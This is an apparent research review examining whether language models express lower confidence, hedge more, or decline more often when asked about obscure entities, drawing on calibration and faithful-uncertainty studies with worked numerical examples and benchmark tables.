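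Using the models' own popularity estimates avoids the search. With these estimates, mean confidence in wrong answers was 0.314 and calibration error was 0.049, no better than isotonic regression without any popularity information.

The researchers also measured confidence by sampling ten more answers from each model, or three from ChatGPT to save money, and taking the share that agreed in meaning. This method needs neither Wikipedia nor marked answers. It gave a mean confidence of 0.317 on wrong answers and a calibration error of 0.150. Different wordings of the same answer don't lower the confidence, because "Mumbai" and "Bombay" count as agreement. The method's disadvantage is that the model must generate several answers to every question.

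### Results that seem to disagree

The multiple-choice study by Abdallah and colleagues measures the popularity of the option the model chose, using its page views relative to the most-viewed option in the same question. As this popularity rises from low to high, confidence stays between 0.54 and 0.59 while accuracy falls from 0.45 to 0.03. Because the measure doesn't track the popularity of the entity in the question, the drop in accuracy doesn't show that models do worst on famous subjects.

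The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers for each of 12,210 questions, and used them to build versions of each question with more or less popular wrong options. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter, A to D. Their detailed figures come from 874 questions in a version where every wrong option is more popular than the right one. Because the most popular option is always wrong in this version, accuracy must be low when the model chooses a very popular option, whatever it knows. Accuracy also doesn't fall steadily as popularity rises. It is 0.46 when the chosen option has low popularity, 0.57 when it has medium popularity and 0.04 when it has high popularity. Confidence at the same three levels is 0.53, 0.57 and 0.52.

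Popular wrong options also had little effect on accuracy. Across 22 models and four question sets, accuracy averaged 43.8% when all the wrong options were more popular than the right one, and 42.5% when the researchers chose the wrong options at random. In a separate test, five models answered only 52% of questions correctly with popular wrong options present, though each had answered those questions correctly without options. The popular names may have drawn probability away from answers the models knew, but the multiple-choice format itself could also have caused the drop. The study gives no figure for random options on the same questions.

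A model is about as confident when it chooses a famous wrong option as when it chooses an obscure option, even though the obscure choice is right far more often. This is consistent with Ni and colleagues' finding that wrong answers can have high probability, but it doesn't show whether confidence depends on the entity in the question.

*TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a clear response to obscurity. It uses *perplexity*, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so less predictable text has higher perplexity. The "Sarajevo" example, with a geometric mean of 0.66, has a perplexity of about 1.5. In six open models, the names of entities with few Wikidata statements, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel, had higher perplexity than the names of well-documented ones, such as London. Most of the differences were statistically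 significant.

Draetta and colleagues also gave the models facts from Wikidata and asked for sentences expressing them in English, Spanish or Italian. Perplexity was higher for obscure entities in five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 135 for obscure entities and 74 for well-known ones. Gemma 3 12B was the exception, with 456 for obscure entities and 797 for well-known ones. A perplexity above 100 implies a typical token probability below 1%, which is surprisingly low for sentences the model itself had just written, possibly because the calculation left out the prompt that listed the facts. The models also did not have to recall anything, so the results don't measure confidence in an answer.

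The three studies are compatible because they measure the probability of different pieces of text. *TailNLG* shows that models give obscure names low probability. Ni and colleagues measure the probability of what comes after such a name, and Abdallah and colleagues measure the probability of a choice between options. A model can give a very low probability to the title of an obscure film and then a high probability to the name of a famous director. Answer probability covers only the director's name, so it leaves out the title, where the film's obscurity is easiest to detect.

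## Do models report lower confidence about obscure entities?

Models usually report lower confidence about obscure entities than about famous ones when asked how sure they are, but their confidence drops much less than their accuracy. Few studies sort stated confidence by popularity, and the most direct one tested models from 2023. Newer models are also overconfident on tests of difficult factual questions, but these tests don't separate questions about obscure entities from questions that are hard for other reasons.

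### Four ways to ask

The table applies four kinds of request to the question about Zijah Sokolović's birthplace. The replies are invented.

| What the user asks for | Request | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage with the answer | Give your best guess and, from 0.0 to 1.0, the chance that it is right. | Sarajevo, 0.85 |
| A percentage before answering | "With what confidence could you answer this question?" | 60% |
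| Yes or no | Are you able to answer this question correctly? | Yes |
| A verbal grade | How likely is your answer, "Sarajevo", to be correct? Choose from ten grades. | Likely |

The request for a percentage with the answer paraphrases a prompt in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The wording of the request for a percentage before the answer comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). *AwarenessBench* (2026) uses a yes-or-no question, asked in a separate turn after the model answers. The ten grades, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", come from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Each grade covers ten percentage points; "Likely", for example, means 60–70%.

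A model that reports its confidence before answering has only the question to go on, so an unfamiliar name is one of its few clues. If it reports its confidence after answering, it can also assess the answer. Calibration can also vary with the number of turns. Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and measured a calibration error of 0.068 when it gave its answer and the probability that the answer was correct in one reply, and 0.131 when they asked for the probability in a second turn.

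Small changes in the wording of a prompt also affect the confidence a model reports. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers to 100 trivia questions fixed and asked two models for their confidence again, using different words with the same meaning. The scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4–9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A difference of a few hundredths between famous and obscure entities therefore means little unless both sets of questions used the same prompt.

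### Training a model to predict whether it knows

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would answer it correctly. They called the prediction *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know". For each TriviaQA question, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the target was 20/30. They added an output to the model that produces a single probability, and trained the whole model to match these targets.

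On trivia questions outside the training set, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when predicting whether it knew the answer, with an AUROC of 0.864. It gave an 18% probability of knowing the answer, or P(IK), for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The prediction depended partly on whether the information was available, but the researchers did not sort their questions by popularity.

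P(IK) transferred unevenly to other tasks. With training only on trivia, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but 0.687 for writing short programs and 0.606 for completing stories, and the predictions were mostly too low. Training on all four tasks raised the AUROC for stories to 0.853.

The researchers also tried training models to write their confidence as a percentage, hoping that a few examples in the prompt would help these models on new tasks. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they used the extra output instead. P(IK) therefore measures what a model can learn to predict with training, which may differ from the confidence an ordinary assistant reports when a user asks.

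### Asking chat models directly

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models without further training. They compared each model's stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, which estimates the answer's probability. On TriviaQA, stated confidence had the lower calibration error for both ChatGPT (0.068 against 0.140) and GPT-4 (0.024 against 0.078). Asking for several guesses with a probability for each sometimes reduced the error further. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's error fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four.

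Despite these promising results, the calibration of stated confidence depends heavily on the questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, GPT-4 chose noticeably less confident verbal grades than it did on trivia, but its numerical confidence still had a calibration error of 0.350.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) compared ways of obtaining a model's confidence from its replies alone. Ni and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that models are often overconfident in wrong answers and rarely underconfident in right ones. In *Popular but Wrong*, they measured confidence by the probability a model gave its answer, partly because models without special training often struggle to state their confidence accurately.

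*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models for their confidence on 200 questions and graded them by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Larger models generally did better, and two models beat the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

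### Direction and size

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous people and 100 about obscure people. It reports 95% confidence in every answer about a famous person and 80% in every answer about an obscure one. Its accuracy is 90% on the famous people and 20% on the obscure ones.

The model reports lower confidence about obscure people, but its confidence falls by only 15 points while its accuracy falls by 70, so its overconfidence grows from 5 points to 60. A user who takes its 80% confidence literally would expect 80 of every 100 answers about obscure people to be right, when only 20 are.

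This model has a poor ECE of 0.325, the average of the two gaps, but a good AUROC of 0.85, because most of its right answers are about famous people and most of its wrong ones are about obscure people. Discarding every answer with a reported confidence below 90% would remove 80 errors and 20 right answers, while a 50% threshold would remove nothing. The reported confidences are useful to someone who has graded enough answers to choose the threshold, but misleading to someone who reads them as probabilities.

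### Stated confidence by popularity

The closest real counterpart to this example is in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group as *Popular but Wrong*. Two versions of GPT-3.5 had to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. One set of 1,513 questions asked for a celebrity's mother or father. A second set reversed the same facts, naming the parent, who is usually less famous, and asking for a child.

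| Model | Question | Accuracy | Marked "certain" | Accuracy when "certain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Celebrity's parent | 58% | 77% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | Parent's child | 13% | 44% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Celebrity's parent | 55% | 64% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Parent's child | 15% | 40% | 35% |

The last column is derived from the paper's other figures. Both models used "certain" less often for the less common questions, but their "certain" answers were also much less reliable. About seven in ten of ChatGPT's "certain" answers about a parent's child were wrong.

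Among wrong answers alone, the share that ChatGPT marked "certain" fell from 68% to 36% on the less common questions, and the share for GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 49% to 31%. Something about these questions therefore lowered the models' stated confidence, beyond the fact that the models got more of them wrong. Obscurity is a plausible cause, but the direction of the question may also matter, because a model may recall a fact when given the celebrity's name but not when given the parent's.

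In the 2024 paper, Ni and colleagues conclude that models judge their knowledge better on the less common questions. They measure how often a model labels a right answer "certain" or a wrong one "uncertain", and ChatGPT's score rose from 62% on the more common questions to 68% on the less common ones. However, 87% of ChatGPT's answers to the less common questions were wrong, so labeling every answer "uncertain" would have scored 87% there. On the more common questions, ChatGPT's 62% beat the 58% it would have scored by labeling every answer "certain".

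The paper also reports that answer probability differed more between common and less common questions than the model's stated confidence did. When the researchers divided the probabilities into two classes, ChatGPT's answers were "uncertain" for 39% of the common questions and 93% of the less common ones. But they chose a separate threshold for each set, using answers already marked right or wrong. These thresholds can account for the low accuracy on the less common questions in a way that a model's stated confidence can't, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of answer probability.

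In a more recent test on rare diseases, *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the clinical findings of real patients and asked for five possible diagnoses, each with a confidence. Eight small open models gave the right diagnosis first for roughly 40% of patients with less rare diseases, but for at most 4.6% of those with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000. Stated confidence remained far too high for the ultra-rare diseases. How well it ranked right diagnoses above wrong ones varied from near chance to an AUROC of 0.90, for a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

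Even a perfect confidence ranking can't make up for such low accuracy. If a model is right in a fraction *p* of cases and a doctor accepts only the most confident fraction *c* of its diagnoses, at most *p*/*c* of the accepted diagnoses are correct (or all of them, if *p* exceeds *c*). With *p* = 0.046 and *c* = 0.10, at least 54% must be wrong. However, the study measures rarity by how many people have a disease, and a rare disease can have a large medical literature. The gap in accuracy remained when Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, but they had too few matched pairs to rule out training exposure as the cause.

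Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, sorted people by how many Wikipedia pages link to them and asked Mistral 7B, a small open model, for their birth dates. The model's confidence, measured as agreement among sampled answers, was better calibrated for the more popular people. The paper gives results for stated confidence only for all people together. Across that whole group, the calibration loss, a squared measure of error, was about a hundred times as large for stated confidence as for agreement.

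### Difficult factual questions

Newer models have more evidence from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, report these results for confidence stated as a number:

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.36 | 0.84 |
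| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The ECE figures leave out questions that a model declined, while the AUROC figures count them as zero confidence. If Llama 4 Scout was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.81 means its average confidence was at least 81% and no more than 19% of its answers were right. Like the model in the worked example, GPT-5 nano had a large calibration error, but its confidence ranked its answers well. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence ranked its answers no better than chance.

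GPT-5 mini's accuracy was nearly 60% on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, and about 20% on SimpleQA. Its calibration error was about the same on both (0.32 and 0.29), while GPT-OSS 120B's rose from 0.31 to 0.56. GPT-5 mini may have lowered its confidence to match the harder questions, or declined many that it would have got wrong. SimpleQA is also difficult for reasons other than obscurity, so these results can't substitute for comparing questions about popular and obscure entities.

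*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports averages for the whole of PopQA, which contains many obscure entities. For ordinary chat models, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.59, compared with 0.08 for P(IK). Much of that difference may come from fitting P(IK) to marked answers, which alone can lower ECE. AUROC gives a fairer comparison, and P(IK) still did better, at 0.82 against 0.65. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about which answers would be right that was missing from their stated confidence.

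Models released in 2026 still report high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six companies, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers in one part of the test, the models rated 120 above 80 and only 15 below 50. The models worked as agents, taking several steps to find an answer, so the test doesn't isolate recall of obscure facts.

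### General fame or the model's own knowledge

A model could report low confidence about an obscure entity because it lacks the information, or because it has learned that few people know about such entities. The difference matters when a model can correctly answer a question about an obscure entity, as GPT-3 did about Sokolović.

Kadavath and colleagues compared P(IK), a model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, in two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. Model B's averages were 0.409 on A's questions and 0.477 on its own. If P(IK) measured only the general difficulty of a question, both models should have had a higher average on the same set. Some of the signal is therefore specific to each model, though the difference is only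 6 or 7 percentage points.

Without such training, models' reports of familiarity seem to follow an entity's general fame more than the model's own knowledge of it. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two entities they recognized better and turned their choices into rankings. The combined rankings correlated at about 0.83 with how well a panel of models recognized the entities in separate tests. But each model's own ranking correlated at about 0.6 with an entity's fame across the panel, and close to zero with that model's own record on entities it demonstrably knew. Still, the models almost never chose an invented name over one they knew.

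Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not solve this problem. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training on other topics from the same question sets, the correlation reached 0.73 for a numerical output like the one used for P(IK).

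On topics unlike those in training, the predictions followed *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option. For *M* options with probabilities *p*<sub>i</sub>, it is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 + \frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when a model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it is certain of one option. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88, whether or not the favored option is right. If that option is wrong, the model's accuracy, measured as the probability it gives the right option, is only 0.01.

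For one Qwen model tested on new medical topics, the trained prediction had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The prediction never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, even for questions where the model consistently chose one wrong option. In arithmetic, where the test topics were closer to the training topics, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues did not sort questions by popularity, but their result suggests that training can lower a model's confidence when it gives several different answers to an obscure question, while leaving confidence high when it consistently gives one famous wrong answer.

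## Do models hedge more when the entity is obscure?

Models rarely hedge by default, so they answer questions about obscure entities roughly as assertively as questions about famous ones. They hedge more when prompted to, but their hedges only loosely match how consistent their answers are. The comparison between obscure and famous entities is partly an inference, because the main studies of wording use question sets with many obscure entities but don't sort the questions by popularity.

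Users seldom ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, and chat services don't normally show token probabilities, so a hedge such as "I think" or "possibly" is the only warning most users get that an answer may be wrong. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, cite a user study suggesting that hedges can make people less likely to over-rely on a model's answers.

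Readers can interpret the same hedge differently. Tao and colleagues consider both 30% and 70% reasonable interpretations of "I believe the answer is apple". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents how confident an answer sounds as a distribution of probabilities, whose spread shows how much readers disagree. Most studies use a single number instead.

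### Comparing wording with consistency

Yona and colleagues score each claim in an answer on two scales from 0 to 1. *Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim based only on the answer's wording, as estimated by Google's Gemini Ultra. *Intrinsic confidence* measures how consistently the model gives the same answer. The researchers sample 20 more answers to each question and use Gemini Ultra to check whether each one contradicts the original. If 5 of the 20 contradict it, confidence is 0.75.

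The wording is *faithful* if decisiveness matches confidence. For an answer *R* that makes *N* claims, *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>N</sub>, the score is one minus the average gap:

$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

The answer to a short factual question usually makes one claim, so there is only one gap to subtract. The table works through a head question and a tail question with invented numbers:

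| Answer | Decisiveness | New answers that contradict it | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante was born in Florence. | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dante was possibly born in Florence. | 0.4 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Sokolović was born in Sarajevo. | 1.0 | 13 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Sokolović was possibly born in Sarajevo. | 0.4 | 13 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The score penalizes unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones, so the same hedge that improves the answer about Sokolović makes the answer about Dante worse.

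### The score of a model that always sounds certain

A simple average of these scores depends heavily on the mix of questions. A model that never hedges would average 0.675 on an equal mix of questions like those about Dante and Sokolović, but 0.935 if 90% were like the Dante question. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness scores within each bin, and then average the bin averages with equal weight. They call the result *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG.

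A model that always sounds certain has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer, so its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence in that answer. Averaging faithfulness evenly over confidence levels from 0 to 1 gives a cMFG of 0.5, which the researchers use as a baseline.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a cMFG of 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, but one that hedges every answer equally can score higher. If its decisiveness is always 0.5, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.25, so its cMFG is 0.75. If it instead adds "probably" to every answer, and readers take that to mean 70%, its cMFG is 0.71. A score above 0.5 may therefore mean only that a model hedges more overall, not that it hedges more on the answers it is less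 sure of. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

### Results from 2024

Yona and colleagues tested five models on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google users, after removing ambiguous questions. One prompt simply asked for a one-sentence answer. Another also told the model to hedge if it was uncertain, and a third added four worked examples to that instruction. The table gives the cMFG scores:

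| Model | PopQA, plain | PopQA, told to hedge | PopQA, with examples | Natural Questions, plain | Natural Questions, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

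With the plain prompt, none of the models hedged any answer. But the highest average confidence on PopQA was only about 0.8, so when asked again, every model often contradicted answers it had stated as certain.

Instructing models to hedge helped some of them, but not reliably. Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA rose from 0.54 to 0.70 with the instruction, but was only 0.53 when the prompt also included examples. In the higher-scoring combinations plotted, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and gave some inconsistent answers without hedging.

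Yona and colleagues also asked the model to give a less specific answer when it was uncertain, such as a country instead of a city. Such an answer could be as honest as a hedge, but scores on PopQA stayed between 0.51 and 0.53.

### Newer models and better prompts

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 16 models and ten question sets, including PopQA and SimpleQA. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and several families of open models. When the models were not asked to hedge, each one's average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54. Many answers contained no hedge even when the model was very uncertain. Harder question sets did not consistently produce less faithful wording. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.51 on PopQA, SimpleQA and a set of math word problems.

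A simple request to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, and its exact wording made little difference. Liu and colleagues then had other language models write longer instructions. These told the model that it was good at judging its own certainty, a skill that psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, and gave examples of hedging phrases. To find out which part helped, the researchers also tested instructions with the hedging phrases but without the claim about self-knowledge. The table gives cMFG on PopQA, with ranges where instructions by different writers gave different results:

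| Model | Simple request | Hedging phrases only | Phrases and claim of self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

At least half of each model's improvement came from the hedging phrases alone. The best score was 0.75, which a model would also get by making every answer sound 50% certain. The scores therefore don't show how much better the models became at choosing which answers to hedge. People who compared the answers preferred those written under the longer instructions to those written under the simple request in 83% of cases, which is evidence that the new wording was more useful.

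Tao and colleagues compared the wording of answers with their correctness instead of their consistency. They trained a small model on human ratings to convert wording into a confidence score. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's default wording separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, and an instruction to hedge raised this only to 0.53. The same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, even though its stated percentages had done no better than chance on the same questions. On PopQA, the instruction raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.67 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.57 to 0.71 for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For some models, then, wording is a better guide to correctness when they are asked to hedge than it is by default.

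### Whether "probably" keeps one meaning

A model's hedges could be useful even if it used them differently from people, as long as it used them consistently. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it gave the same answer nine times in ten, a program could learn to interpret "perhaps" as 90%.

Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one hedging expression, or *marker*, per sentence. For each marker, they averaged the model's confidence, again measured by resampling, over all sentences that contained it. They counted the absence of a hedge as a marker too.

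The averages were fairly stable within a question set but less so between sets. Liu and Cohan used a marker's average from one part of a set to predict confidence in new sentences. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 when the new sentences came from the same set and 0.26 when they came from a different one. Across all 13 models, the errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 within a set and from 0.12 to 0.29 between sets.

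For a typical GPT-5 marker, the standard deviation between sets was 18% of the mean. If "probably" were typical and had an average confidence of 0.80, that average would vary between sets with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The 18% figure covers all markers together, so "probably" might be more stable than most, but models don't generally use a marker with the same confidence from one set to another.

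Different markers also corresponded to similar levels of confidence, so the choice between "probably" and "possibly" carried little information. For most models, the order of markers by confidence was similar across question sets, but this was partly because unhedged sentences usually had high confidence. Without unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. In these models, the presence of a hedge indicates confidence more reliably than the particular word used.

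For GPT-5 and several other models, the same marker, such as "probably", tended to indicate lower confidence on question sets where the model was less accurate. If this also holds within a set, "probably" would indicate lower confidence in an answer about an obscure actor than in one about a famous actor. A reader who learned to trust the word on familiar subjects would then trust it too much on obscure ones.

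Liu and Cohan also tried an instruction like those in *MetaFaith* on four models, and it made the confidence levels behind different markers even more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread in these levels, as a share of their mean, fell from 0.29 to 0.13. This is some reason to suspect that such instructions improve cMFG partly by making models hedge more overall.

### Evidence about obscure entities in particular

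A direct test of whether a model hedges more on obscure entities than on famous ones would sort questions by popularity and compare the wording of the answers in each group. An average over all of PopQA can't show this difference. Studies that sort questions by popularity tend to measure something other than hedging. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), for example, had models write about rivers, disasters and cars. GPT-5's factual accuracy was 0.74–0.88 for well-known subjects and 0.50–0.63 for obscure ones, but these scores don't measure how certain the text sounded.

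With the plain prompt, the five models Yona and colleagues tested hedged none of their answers, so they answered questions about obscure entities as assertively as questions about well-known ones. If a model hedges occasionally, its average hedging rate doesn't show whether it hedges more when the entity is obscure.

The hedging rates in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) give a rough idea of how much more models might hedge about obscure entities. When not asked to hedge, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Suppose these rates apply to famous and obscure entities alike, and a model is right 90% of the time about famous people and 20% of the time about obscure ones. It would then hedge about 12% of its answers about famous people and 22% of its answers about obscure people, even though 80% of its answers about obscure people would be wrong.

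The real difference could be larger if obscurity itself prompts hedging, but another result from the same study makes this seem less likely. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to questions that lacked information needed to identify their subject, and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions. This difference was not statistically significant.

Gottesman and Geva provide the closest evidence about individual entities. Their probe, KEEN, uses a model's internal activity as it processes an entity's name to predict what share of questions about that entity the model will answer correctly. Both models they tested, Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B, hedged more often on questions about entities for which KEEN predicted a smaller share of correct answers.

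This result concerns how much a model knows about an entity, which page views predict only weakly. The researchers also defined hedging narrowly, counting responses that contained phrases such as "I don't know", "I'm not sure" or "could you provide more information", but their list left out "probably" and "possibly". Many of the responses they counted may therefore have declined the question or asked for details instead of giving a qualified answer. Pythia is a base model, so when it produces a listed phrase such as "can anyone help me", it may just be continuing the text in the style of a forum post.

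### Stable errors and declined questions

Resampling measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it names the same wrong director for an obscure film in all 20 new answers, its confidence is 1.0, and stating the wrong name without hedging gets a perfect faithfulness score even though it misleads the reader. Yona and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to compare a model's wording with its own uncertainty rather than with the facts.

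Wrong answers that a model repeats when resampled are probably a minority of its errors, since the sampled answers in Ni and colleagues' study mostly disagreed with wrong answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives a reason to expect even fewer of these repeated errors about obscure entities. Errors based on something the model associates with the subject made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects but only 1% of answers about the least popular. Other errors made up 34% of answers about the most popular subjects and 94% about the least popular. Models plausibly repeat errors based on associations more consistently than other errors, though these figures don't test this. If they do, resampling should detect uncertainty better for obscure subjects than for famous ones.

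The decisiveness scores may also be inaccurate. Liu and colleagues added hedges to 300 answers to PopQA questions and compared automatic scores with human ratings of the same hedges. The correlation with human ratings was 0.21 for Yona and colleagues' scoring method and 0.67 for Liu and colleagues' own. This makes the scores less certain for models that were told to hedge, but it hardly affects the finding that models seldom hedge by default, since an answer without a hedge is easy to score.

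Responses such as "I don't know" are also difficult to score because they make no claim. Yona and colleagues excluded them, which removed 1% of responses to the plain prompt and 10% of responses when the prompt told models to hedge. If models decline mainly when the entity is obscure, this exclusion removes many of the cases in which a model showed its uncertainty.

Other studies treat declined questions differently. The scoring instructions in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) give them the maximum decisiveness of 1. This choice can affect a model's average faithfulness. For example, if a model declines five questions about obscure people and answers five others without hedging, with a confidence of 0.3, its average is 0.30 when the declined questions are excluded. When they are included with a decisiveness of 1, the average depends on the confidence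 assigned to them. It is 0.65 if their confidence is set to 1 because repeated refusals don't contradict one another, and 0.15 if it is set to 0 because the model has no answer.

Tao and colleagues count declined questions as zero confidence when they calculate AUROC, so a model that never hedges its answers can still score well by declining the questions it would have got wrong. This may partly explain why GPT-5 mini's default wording had an AUROC of 0.76 on SimpleQA but only 0.57 on PopQA.

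## Do models decline more often when the entity is obscure?

Some models decline more often when an entity is obscure, but others answer almost every question, even those about things that don't exist. How often a model declines also depends on the type of entity and the wording of the prompt, so frequent declining doesn't by itself show that a model recognizes when it lacks information.

### Right, wrong and declined

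A test of this behavior has to separate three outcomes: right answers, wrong answers and declined questions. Suppose three models each receive 100 questions about obscure people:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those answered | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 0 | 20% | 0.20 | −60 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50% | 0.29 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 88 | 83% | 0.18 | +8 |

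Accuracy counts declined questions as failures, so models A and B both score 20% even though A gives four times as many wrong answers as B. Model C has the lowest accuracy, but its answers are the most reliable.

The last two columns show how common tests score declined questions. SimpleQA and its corrected version, SimpleQA Verified, use the F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives no points for declining. Model B scores highest under the F-score, while model C scores highest under the AA-Omniscience rule.

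The two rules also reward guessing differently. With *N* questions, *t* attempts and *c* right answers, the F-score simplifies to 2*c*/(*N* + *t*), so one more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds *c*/(*N* + *t*). For model B, that threshold is 20/140, or about 14%. When a test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

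None of these scores shows whether obscurity makes a model decline, because they don't break down how often it declines by the entity's popularity. Question difficulty can't be used in place of obscurity, because questions about famous entities can also be hard. For example, few people could name the street where a famous president lived as a student.

### Fabricated entities

Questions about fabricated entities are simpler to score because any specific claim about the entity is made up, so researchers don't need a list of right answers. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes such a task. In one of its examples, a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, and the model replies that it is known for its unique collections of novels. The test generates new questions each time it runs, because models might learn a fixed list from later training text.

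*HalluLens* also has a task with short questions based on Wikipedia, all of which an ideal model would answer. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on the questions about nonexistent entities but fail this task.

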